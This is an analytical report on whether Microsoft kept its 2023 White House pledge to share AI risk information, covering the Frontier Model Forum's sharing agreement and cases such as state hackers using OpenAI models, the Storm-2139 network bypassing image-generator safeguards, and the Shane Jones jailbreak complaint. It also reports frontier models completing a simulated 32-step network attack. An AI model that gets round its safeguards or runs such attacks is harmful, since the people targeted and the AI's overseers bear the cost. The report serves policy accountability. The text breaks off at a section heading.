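# Whether Microsoft kept its 2023 White House pledge to share AI risk information

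## What Microsoft promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the companies intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The second commitment, called "the pledge" from here on, was to share information on AI risks among companies and with governments. Whether Microsoft kept the pledge depends a good deal on its terms, which required less than most summaries suggest.

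The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses, and to work toward sharing risk information. They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer. Microsoft endorsed all eight in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* and added several of its own.

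### The wording of the pledge

The pledge has a one-sentence heading and a paragraph beneath it. In the heading, the companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on three subjects. The broadest is "trust and safety risks", which the White House did not define. The second is "dangerous or emergent capabilities". Dangerous capabilities are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and emergent ones are abilities that appear without anyone having planned them. The third is attempts to circumvent safeguards, which means trying to get a model to do what its safety measures are meant to prevent, and a prompt that succeeds at this is called a jailbreak.

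The phrase "work toward" makes the commitment weak, because a company could hold meetings about sharing information for three years, never share any, and still argue that it had complied.

In the paragraph beneath, the companies use a firmer verb, but not for sharing information. They "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or beyond the most capable level of its time.) The example given is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, the federal standards agency. Risk information first appears in the next sentence, where the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of news about frontier capabilities and emerging threats. So a company could join a forum, help it write standards, share nothing about any jailbreak, and still have done the one thing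 in the paragraph that it plainly committed to do. In the closing sentence, the companies are to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which they could do without telling a government anything in particular.

Lawyers and researchers summarized the pledge in quite different ways. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described an agreement to share standards and best practices. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), treated the forum as the way companies would share more about risks. Ee and O'Brien gave the strongest version in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research group GovAI, where they described a promise to share findings on how malicious users could get around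 safeguards. Their summary omits the pledge's words "work toward", though it is probably what most people would want the pledge to mean.

### Microsoft's own fourteen points

Microsoft had also drafted its own promises in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023), which is dated two days before the announcement. The document lists fourteen promises, first briefly and then in more detail, and the two versions do not always match.

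Item 7 is the closest to the pledge. In the short version, Microsoft "will participate in an approved multistakeholder exchange of information" about critical threats to highly capable models, which is a firmer commitment than any the White House obtained on the subject. In the long version, Microsoft accepts that companies and governments need to exchange such information quickly, but is only "supportive of exploring appropriate models" for doing so. It names no exchange, approving body or date. The item is also narrower than the pledge, because threats *to* a model most naturally means theft and attack, whereas the pledge also covers what a model might enable people to do to others.

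Item 2 is easier to check because it gives a date and a recipient. Microsoft, together with Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic and OpenAI, would work with the White House and federal agencies to find or set up a forum for evaluation standards. The standards were to be clear enough for third parties to assess independently. Microsoft also promised to update the White House on progress at the end of 2023. The update was to be about standards, with no mention of risks discovered along the way, and Microsoft did not promise to publish it. Ee and O'Brien noted that the same four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, five days after the White House announcement.

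Under item 1, independent experts would red-team Microsoft's high-risk systems before deployment, and Microsoft would share summaries with "key stakeholders as appropriate". Microsoft did not specify who these stakeholders were, and they could include customers, government agencies or rival laboratories. The detailed text sets different duties depending on who trained the model. For OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft would refer customers to whatever results OpenAI made available. Microsoft promised more for highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future". Outside experts would test these for dangerous capabilities before release, and Microsoft would share summarized results.

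The cybersecurity list under item 6 is more concrete, largely because it extends routines Microsoft already had. Microsoft promised to disclose vulnerabilities in its AI technology through its process for CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It would follow coordinated disclosure for flaws in its supply chain, telling the affected party privately before publishing. It would withhold details that could put customers or competitors in imminent danger. These commitments do involve sharing risk information, but it is doubtful how much of the pledge they cover, because a jailbreak is not obviously a software vulnerability. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft's programme for rewarding people who find flaws excluded jailbreaks.

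In the same list, Microsoft promised to use threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking or misusing systems and how. This included intelligence from the federal government. Microsoft did not promise to share any in return.

The document's fullest account of information sharing is under item 8, where Microsoft backs a licensing law for highly capable models. Under that law, developers would notify a regulator before large training runs, and data-centre operators, developers and the regulator would continuously exchange threat intelligence. Microsoft promised to support the creation of this regime but did not promise to follow its rules before it existed.

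### Which models the pledge covered

Where a commitment in the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean that only the next generation of models was covered.

The pledge was an awkward fit for Microsoft because the models it trained itself were smaller than the frontier models it offered from OpenAI. In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, Microsoft said it worked closely with OpenAI on frontier models, which it offered to customers and built into products such as Bing Chat. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose Phi-4, a small model, as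 the flagship Microsoft model to assess as of the end of 2024.

The scope clause may not have applied to the pledge at all. Five of the other commitments refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", but the pledge does not, and it mentions no particular model. This reading fits the wording best. If it is right, the pledge committed Microsoft to making some effort to share whatever it learned about AI risks, no matter who had trained the model. That would include attacks that its security staff saw on Azure, jailbreaks of Bing Chat, and findings from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4.

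The narrower reading also has some support. The word "frontier" appears twice in the pledge's paragraph, and Ee and O'Brien thought it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. If the clause does apply, the pledge required nothing of Microsoft for its Phi models. It would still have required something for the successors to GPT-4 that Microsoft received from OpenAI, because the July clause covers models based on how powerful they are and doesn't mention who built them.

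In September 2023 eight more companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The standard for comparison became "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", probably because several of the new signatories, including Adobe and Salesforce, were far from the industry frontier and would have had to do little under the July clause. Under the new wording, Microsoft could not have argued that its own models were too small to count, because any new model that beat its previous best would have been covered.

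But the September text is looser in another way, because it says the forum would share risk information only "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", a condition that the July version of the pledge lacks. Microsoft knew frontier models mainly through a commercial partner, so an exception for contracts could allow it to withhold much of what it knew about their risks.

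The September wording apparently did not bind Microsoft. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents a "second round" of commitments from eight named companies, and nothing in it extends the new terms to the first seven. In October, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) still referred to the commitments the company had adopted in July. Wang and colleagues describe the White House as having modified the scope, and they drew on both versions when deciding which models to assess, which is reasonable for comparing sixteen companies on one scale. The fairer standard for judging Microsoft alone is the text it agreed to, which has the narrower scope clause and no exception for contracts.

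The dispute matters less than it did, because Microsoft now trains large models itself. At its Build conference in 2026, the company claimed that people in blind tests had preferred its in-house model MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) cautioned that the claim still needed neutral replication. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story, states that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff in October 2026 that a newer model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after training on a quarter of the computing power. If Microsoft's comparisons are even roughly right, both models are far beyond GPT-4. The list of models from 2023 fits poorly with a stricter reading in which the "current"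 frontier moves over time and only a record-setting model would ever count. Suleyman added that Microsoft had made the comparison privately and in confidence, which suggests that the company knows a good deal about its partner's models that outsiders do not.

### What would count as keeping it

The pledge had no penalty for breaking it, no duty to report on it and no definition of completion. Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance terms in the announcement, but the firm noted that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as such. Still, a breach of such a loose promise would be hard to prove. In an interview carried in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, spoke of using "every lever that we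 have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but according to the same story, there was no exact outline of how that would work. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were still standing after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

Since the White House set no standard for success, anyone judging Microsoft has to supply one. Three distinctions do most of the work.

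As worded, the pledge required effort rather than a particular result, so Microsoft could keep it by doing very little. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but often implementing them weakly. The White House's publicity described a stronger commitment. Its September fact sheet said the new signers were committing "to sharing information across the industry and with governments", although the text they signed still began with "work toward".

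Membership of a forum is public, but it does not show whether Microsoft shared anything there. What members exchange is mostly kept private, for good reason, since a working jailbreak is dangerous to circulate widely. Wang and colleagues concede that companies may be keeping promises without giving public evidence, as only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. The lack of a visible exchange therefore does not prove that Microsoft shared nothing.

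Non-public sharing means passing unpublished risk information to a limited set of recipients who are restricted in what they may do with it. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for this kind of sharing, so Meta got none for releasing material about its models to everyone. The pledge itself contains no such restriction, and a public report on hackers' methods does reach other companies and governments. But there is a good argument for the stricter view. The sixth commitment already obliged companies to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and test results, so much of the pledge to share information would be redundant if publication were enough. The argument is weaker for safeguard circumvention by real attackers, which the sixth commitment does not mention. A published report on that may be as useful as a private one if it comes soon enough and has enough detail for another company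 to act on.

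## Sharing with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum

Microsoft met the pledge's firmest clause, to join or establish a forum, within a week by founding the FMF with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 26 July 2023. Fortune (2023) called the FMF a trade organization that would help craft regulations and policies. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported a more technical programme of evaluations, benchmarks and best practices. Amazon and Meta joined later, so the FMF now includes all seven companies that took the pledge in July 2023 except Inflection.

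In March 2025, 20 months after the pledge, the FMF's members signed an agreement that gave them a way to pass each other confidential warnings, which founding the FMF had not done by itself. The FMF announced the agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

### Why it took 20 months

According to the announcement, the FMF spent the preceding year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies would share and to set up legal protections. That puts the start of this work around spring 2024. The announcement does not explain the gap of about eight months before then.

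Antitrust law was probably the main legal obstacle, because rivals who regularly exchange private information can use it to coordinate their prices or products. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing market conditions, effects on competition and business justifications case by case. In 2026 comments to the government, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) described this process as expensive and often unpredictable. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about a company's business plans. But dangerous capabilities were one of the pledge's three subjects, and a company that warns competitors that its unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen also tells them something about what it is about to launch.

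The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaborations among competitors in 2000, with a safe harbour for groups holding no more than 20% of a market. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The withdrawal is a poor explanation for the delay, because the guidelines were in force for the first 17 months after the pledge, and the FMF's members signed their agreement three months after the withdrawal. The safe harbour probably wouldn't have protected the members anyway, since together they must hold far more than 20% of the market for frontier models.

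In 2023 Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease the antitrust worries, but it does not seem to have settled them. The law firm Winston & Strawn reported that the two agencies asked in February 2026 for public comments on new guidance. In its reply, ICLE cited frontier AI as a field where legal uncertainty was holding back cooperation, and gave the example of a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market. ICLE was arguing for wider safe harbours, so it had reason to stress the problem, but it also quoted Anthropic asking for more clarity.

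Companies had other reasons to withhold information. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the FMF wrote that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It advised against requiring companies to report a problem to a regulator because they had shared it with each other, since they would then share less. The FMF itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a May 2026 workshop, which NIST (2026) posted under the same title. The advice is sensible for a scheme that depends on goodwill, but it also means Microsoft could tell five competitors about a serious flaw without the government learning of it.

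### What the agreement covers

The members have not published the agreement, so outsiders have to rely on the FMF's descriptions of it. Taking part is voluntary and, so far, open only to FMF members, who may exchange three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. The FMF's examples include jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on the identity of a suspected attacker.
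- Capabilities of concern are dangerous capabilities by another name, for example an ability to help develop biological weapons.

The agreement matches the pledge well on safeguard circumvention and dangerous capabilities, but much less well on "trust and safety risks". The FMF describes the agreement as narrowly scoped to key risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Fraud, harassment and sexual images of children are everyday trust and safety problems for a company like Microsoft, and they seem to fall outside it. A member could therefore share everything the agreement allows and still cover only part of the pledge. The FMF defends the narrow scope by saying that a short list lets it bring together the teams building the defences and give them information they can use.

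The threats category covers attacks on models, so it is narrower than its name suggests. It does not clearly cover a hacker who uses an ordinary account to ask a model to refine malware, although the FMF lets recipients use shared information to build profiles of attackers.

Recipients may use the information they receive only for certain purposes, and the FMF's brief lists nine. These include improving threat detection, testing models, preparing for incidents, strengthening safeguards and generating synthetic training data to fix a known safety gap. Every use has to serve safety or security, which presumably rules out using ideas from a competitor's warning to make a product more capable. That limit should reassure both antitrust lawyers and the company that sent the warning.

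The FMF also says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It does not explain how the technical systems work. Its announcement and its brief do not mention any duty to share information or any penalty for misusing a competitor's information.

### What the members have exchanged

Before the agreement, the FMF tried out information sharing with material that two members had already published. It held briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. The announcement lists no contribution from Microsoft, but it gives only examples, so Microsoft may have contributed too.

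The FMF's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, gave the first account of results under the agreement. The FMF said members had "successfully shared the covered information above", which refers to all three categories, and mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Sharing jailbreaks is useful because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards will often defeat another's with small changes. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from a legitimate biologist or security researcher as easily as from an attacker. In its May brief, the FMF said shared information had produced "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't describe any of them.

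Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. The committee published his statement in the same file as the *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), by a Google vice president. Meserole confirmed that all six members, including Microsoft, were party to a voluntary "side agreement" on sharing, and urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which the FMF still considered unclear more than a year after the members signed the agreement.

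The FMF has made these claims without saying how many items the members exchanged, when they exchanged them, or which company sent what. Its February statement would be true even if two companies had swapped one item in each category and the other four had sent nothing. The May brief names Microsoft as one of the six companies among which the FMF had piloted sharing. The FMF has published nothing that links Microsoft more directly to an exchange, and the brief does not show whether Microsoft sent information or only received it.

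According to the February update, the FMF also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside the FMF, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up further channels among industry, governments and others "as needed". In May it was still working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". By then the FMF had a working channel only for its member companies, though Microsoft could still talk to governments directly.

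### The April 2026 cooperation against model copying

The most specific public evidence that companies share information through the FMF is about the copying of AI models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and the companies call it adversarial when it breaks their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to ICLE's summary of the report, the companies were still unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other.

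It is debatable whether this counts as sharing information about AI risks. Meserole argued in testimony that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, so anyone with access to it can misuse it freely. That is a real safety concern, but copying also takes business from the American companies, so they would have had good reason to cooperate against it even without a pledge.

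Bloomberg mentioned Microsoft as a co-founder of the FMF but did not list it among the companies sharing information. This does not prove that Microsoft stayed out. The three listed companies make some of the models that competitors would most like to copy, and Bloomberg's sources may have had no reason to discuss a fourth. Still, Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models through Azure, so it could well have seen attempts to copy them that the other members would want to know about.

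The same three companies cooperated in other ways later in the year. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the three companies' plans for a new standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027.

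Microsoft's Suleyman was also calling for cooperation at the time. In an interview reported by Fortune, he said that coordination meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties", but would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any coming safety pact (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI two weeks later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

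None of this breaks the 2023 pledge, which let Microsoft choose its forum. But it suggests that Microsoft may not always take part when the leading developers cooperate on safety.

### Whether membership shows that Microsoft shares

Well before the FMF's members signed any agreement, critics complained that outsiders could not check whether companies were keeping the White House commitments. In Transformer's review of July 2024, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said that the companies had assembled the "trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through, and that poor transparency made compliance hard to track. Fergusson was discussing the commitments in general and gave the example of red-teaming, for which the companies had not released results.

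The 2025 agreement has the same weakness. Its text is secret, outsiders don't know whether the members can enforce it, and almost everything the public knows about its use comes from the FMF. The FMF is an industry-supported non-profit with the legal status of a business association. It has a policy against lobbying, but it is not a neutral judge of whether its members are cooperating.

The FMF says that some of the tools and resources it hopes to distribute are too sensitive for public release. That is a convincing reason not to publish the risk information itself. For example, a detailed account of how a model had assisted with a weapon would be at least as dangerous in public as a working jailbreak. Companies would also share less if every submission could lead to a news story about a flaw in their product.

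But this doesn't justify keeping everything secret. The text of the agreement probably wouldn't help an attacker, apart perhaps from a few technical details that the members could remove. Publishing the number of reports Microsoft submitted each year wouldn't make any model less safe either. A better objection to publishing figures for each company is that a firm with many reports might look careless when it was only being candid. The FMF could avoid this problem by publishing one figure for all six members, but its progress update did not include one.

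As a member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), Microsoft can share risk information with other AI companies, and it now has legal protections for doing so that did not exist in 2023. Because the pledge was only to "work toward" sharing, founding the FMF and signing the agreement are probably enough to satisfy its wording on sharing with other companies. They do not show that Microsoft has ever told a competitor about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability. It probably has shared something, because the FMF reports benefits across its member firms, and the other members would presumably object before long to one that only took information. But this is a guess about how such groups work, and no record of a Microsoft submission supports it. Microsoft could settle the question by stating whether it has submitted anything, without describing any flaws.

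## Reports on hackers and others who misused AI models

The clearest public evidence that Microsoft has shared AI risk information with another company comes from its work with OpenAI, outside the FMF. On 14 February 2024, about seven months after the pledge, the two companies announced that hackers linked to four governments had been using OpenAI's language models and had lost their accounts. Microsoft published its report as *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), and OpenAI published its own as *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

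### The February 2024 case

Microsoft knew who the hackers were. Its threat intelligence team was tracking more than 300 groups, including 160 that worked for states, and it collected information from the infrastructure they used. Microsoft passed this to OpenAI, which could then look for the same groups among its own users. OpenAI would probably have struggled to recognize them from their prompts alone, since most of what they asked for was ordinary:

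- Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar and wanted help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea, read up on publicly known software flaws, and drafted text probably meant for deceptive emails.
- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website. It also asked for coding help and for ways to avoid detection.
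- Charcoal Typhoon, a group affiliated with the Chinese state, researched companies and security tools, generated scripts, and used the models for translation and for messages to possible targets.
- Salmon Typhoon, also affiliated with the Chinese state, asked about intelligence agencies and notable people, translated technical papers and fixed errors in code.

Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine. It also reported that the model refused when the group asked for code that might have had a malicious purpose.

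Both companies judged the misuse to be minor. Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, and no especially novel methods. OpenAI said that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond those of publicly available tools that did not use AI. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, though it cited earlier tests with outside security experts that had similar results. OpenAI said it had terminated the accounts it identified, and Microsoft reported that all accounts and assets associated with the five groups had been disabled, but neither company said how many there were.

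Other AI companies could learn from the published version what kinds of behaviour to look for, but not which of their own users to investigate. Microsoft listed the names that other researchers use for each group and sorted the misuse into nine categories. It was working to add these categories to the catalogues of hackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, so that security teams would have a common vocabulary. But it left out account details, prompts and most dates. Some of the information was also old by the time it was published, because Salmon Typhoon had been using the models throughout 2023.

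### The promise to notify other AI companies

With the report, Microsoft published four principles for dealing with state-backed hackers and manipulators and the cybercrime groups it tracks. It said it would act against their use of its own AI services, regularly exchange information with "other stakeholders", and tell the public what it had done "as appropriate". The remaining principle is the closest Microsoft has come to stating a procedure for sharing. When it detects such a group using another company's AI, Microsoft "will promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data". The provider can then check the findings and act under its own policies.

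This principle is much firmer than "work toward" because it states what triggers the duty and who must be told. It makes no exception for competitors. However, it doesn't define "promptly" or "relevant data", and it covers only part of the pledge. If Microsoft's own testers found a jailbreak that worked on a competitor's model, or noticed that the model could help with a weapon, the principle would not require them to tell anyone, because no hacker would be involved.

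Microsoft said the principles built on "our voluntary commitments to advance responsible AI innovation", which is nearly the title of its own fourteen-point document from July 2023, but it did not mention the White House pledge by name. OpenAI drew a slightly more direct link to its earlier promises, saying that exchanging information about state-linked hackers reflected its "voluntary commitment" to safe, secure and transparent AI.

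### How much the case proves

The two posts were public, so they don't meet the stricter test of non-public sharing. The exchange behind them does, because Microsoft gave OpenAI unpublished information about particular hackers, and OpenAI acted on it. This is good evidence that Microsoft kept the part of the pledge about sharing trust and safety risks among companies, provided those risks include misuse by foreign intelligence services, as they surely should.

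The case has little to do with safeguard circumvention, since the hackers mostly asked for things the models would have given anyone. It also does not show whether Microsoft kept its promise to share information with governments, because neither company mentioned telling a government.

The bigger limitation is the relationship between the two firms. In a court filing a year later, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company said that it had begun investing in OpenAI in 2019, that OpenAI had trained its models on Microsoft's infrastructure, and that the models now ran in Azure. Hackers who abused OpenAI's models were therefore partly Microsoft's problem too, and in February 2024 Microsoft wrote of protecting "our mutual customers".

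The pledge refers to sharing "among companies" and doesn't require them to be rivals, so on a fair reading the exchange counts. But sharing is hardest when the information would help a competitor or embarrass the company that sends it, and Microsoft ran little risk of either by warning a partner whose products it sold.

### Storm-2139 and the other companies it targeted

A criminal case that began in the summer of 2024 was a better test, because the people involved had also targeted competing AI companies. In July, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone had stolen a customer's access code for an image generator and was bypassing its safeguards to make sexualized pictures of celebrities. More stolen codes soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft later attributed the abuse to a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members allegedly built tools for breaking into AI services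 and sold the access to others.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court allowed the company to seize a website that their network depended on. Microsoft made the case public in January 2025, after the court unsealed the complaint. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada wrote for Microsoft that it had cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. In February, Microsoft named four defendants in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* and said they were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

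The amended complaint is the most useful document for judging the pledge. Microsoft alleged that one defendant had a version of the software designed for Google's cloud platform, along with what looked like stolen Google credentials. Two others allegedly had versions that worked with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and "several other companies' generative AI services". Microsoft was tracking this group and had evidence that the group was targeting other providers, so under its principle from a year earlier, it should have told those providers promptly.

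Microsoft may well have warned the other targets, since lawyers preparing such a complaint would have had good reason to talk to them, but its published accounts of the case do not mention it. In May 2025 Microsoft described helping the customers whose codes had been stolen, informing known victims of the images, and referring people to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. It acknowledged there that the tools also worked against "other companies' AI platforms", but did not say whether it had warned those companies. The referrals are a form of sharing with governments, though about suspects rather than weaknesses in models.

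The lawsuit was a slow way to warn anyone, because about six months passed between the first discovery and the unsealing. Until then, Microsoft could have told other companies about the network only in private. Microsoft sensibly left the prompts and images out of the filings to keep them from spreading, but this meant that another company could not use the filings to check whether the same prompts worked on its own image generator. Microsoft described the users' methods in general terms in May 2025, after it had blocked those methods in its own products.

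A private warning would have been far more useful here than a public one. The FMF agreement of March 2025 came too late for the first warnings, and it was probably too narrow to cover sexual images anyway.

### SesameOp

The best evidence that Microsoft has followed its notification principle since 2024 also involves OpenAI. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders were investigating a break-in by intruders who had kept their access for months when they found malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service for software developers. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI then disabled an access key and an account that the intruders had probably used. Microsoft published its report on the malware, *SesameOp* (2025), in November.

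This is very close to what the principle describes. Microsoft saw a hacker using another provider's service and passed on data that the provider could act on. Outsiders can't judge whether it did so promptly, because Microsoft did not say when it told OpenAI. The public learned of it about four months after the discovery.

SesameOp was less clearly an AI risk. The intruders used OpenAI's service to leave and collect messages, and the review found that their account had made only limited use of it. Microsoft said the method did not exploit a vulnerability, and an ordinary online storage service could probably have worked just as well. The case shows that Microsoft and OpenAI have a working channel for sharing information about security problems, but it is little evidence of whether they share information about dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks.

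### What Microsoft was publishing by 2026

Microsoft's public reports became more alarming as hackers made more use of AI. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), a follow-up to the February 2024 report, described hackers using AI throughout their attacks, sometimes by jailbreaking models and sometimes by using them as intended. A month later, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) put the share of people who clicked on links in AI-assisted phishing emails at 54%, against about 12% for traditional ones. Microsoft called this a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, which is an increase of 350%. People still typically directed the attacks.

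The Digital Defense Report, Microsoft's yearly survey of cyberattacks, covers much more than AI. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which presented the 2025 edition, led with criminals' desire for money. AI is far more prominent in the 2026 edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft (2026) opened it by warning that AI agents were "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle".

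In a summary for security chiefs that an employee posted in November, Microsoft (2026) set out the main AI findings:

- Two frontier models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The network had no defenders.
- Openly available models were about seven months behind closed ones at running such attacks.
- Autonomous attacks of growing complexity had begun to appear outside the laboratory in July 2026, but the numbers were still low, and people still directed most complex break-ins to a meaningful extent.
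- Jailbreaks made up 16% of the attack activity that Microsoft observed against AI systems on Azure. The largest category, at 52%, was the injection of malicious links.

These findings cover all three of the pledge's subjects and are far from the mild conclusions of February 2024. The first finding concerns a dangerous capability in other developers' models, the kind of information governments most wanted. But the summary relied on Anthropic for evidence of an AI-assisted espionage campaign and on the security firm Sysdig for the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. The UK's AI Security Institute had independently reached a similar result on simulated attacks.

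The figures on jailbreaks come from Microsoft's own systems, so only Microsoft could have supplied them. They could help another company decide how much effort to put into its defences, but they would not help it block a particular prompt, and a yearly report would be too slow for that anyway.

In one of the report's ten headline findings, Microsoft (2026) praises "shared threat intelligence", but its explanation is mostly about how a single organization should connect the warnings from its own email, cloud and other systems. The finding is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft kept its pledge. It is good advice for customers, and Microsoft sells products that connect warnings in this way.

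Microsoft would probably have published most of this without the pledge. Reports on hackers advertise its security business, and the SesameOp report lists the Microsoft products that detect the malware. In April 2026 Microsoft described its ability to "share intelligence at scale" as part of what set it apart. The reports still count as information sharing, because the pledge did not require a particular motive, but they are weak evidence that the pledge changed what Microsoft did.

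### The Shane Jones complaint

Microsoft chose what to disclose in the cases above, but a few weeks before the February 2024 report, one of its engineers, Shane Jones, accused it of suppressing a warning. He made the accusation in a letter to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general on 30 January 2024. Jones said he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft also used in its products. He reported it inside Microsoft, which directed him to OpenAI. In December 2023 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. According to Jones, his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted, and he deleted it.

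Microsoft replied that it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. It also said that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI, which said it had investigated immediately. Both companies said that the technique did not get past their safety systems. In March, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's own image tool. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards.

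The pledge covered the subject of Jones's complaint, since he was reporting that safeguards had been circumvented. It probably did not cover what he said Microsoft had done to him, because the companies promised nothing about employees who wanted to tell the public. If Microsoft's account is accurate, the report reached the company that could fix the model, which was the pledge's purpose. Asking an employee to take down a post about a possible flaw is also consistent with coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for security flaws.

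Jones's case is harder to dismiss on the question of sharing information with governments. Microsoft and OpenAI had decided that the technique did not work, so by their own reasoning they had nothing to report to a government. Jones disagreed, and members of Congress heard about the dispute from him. The pledge gave those members no way to find out who was right, because it let each company decide which weaknesses were real enough to share.

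## Sharing with governments, and how outside researchers scored Microsoft

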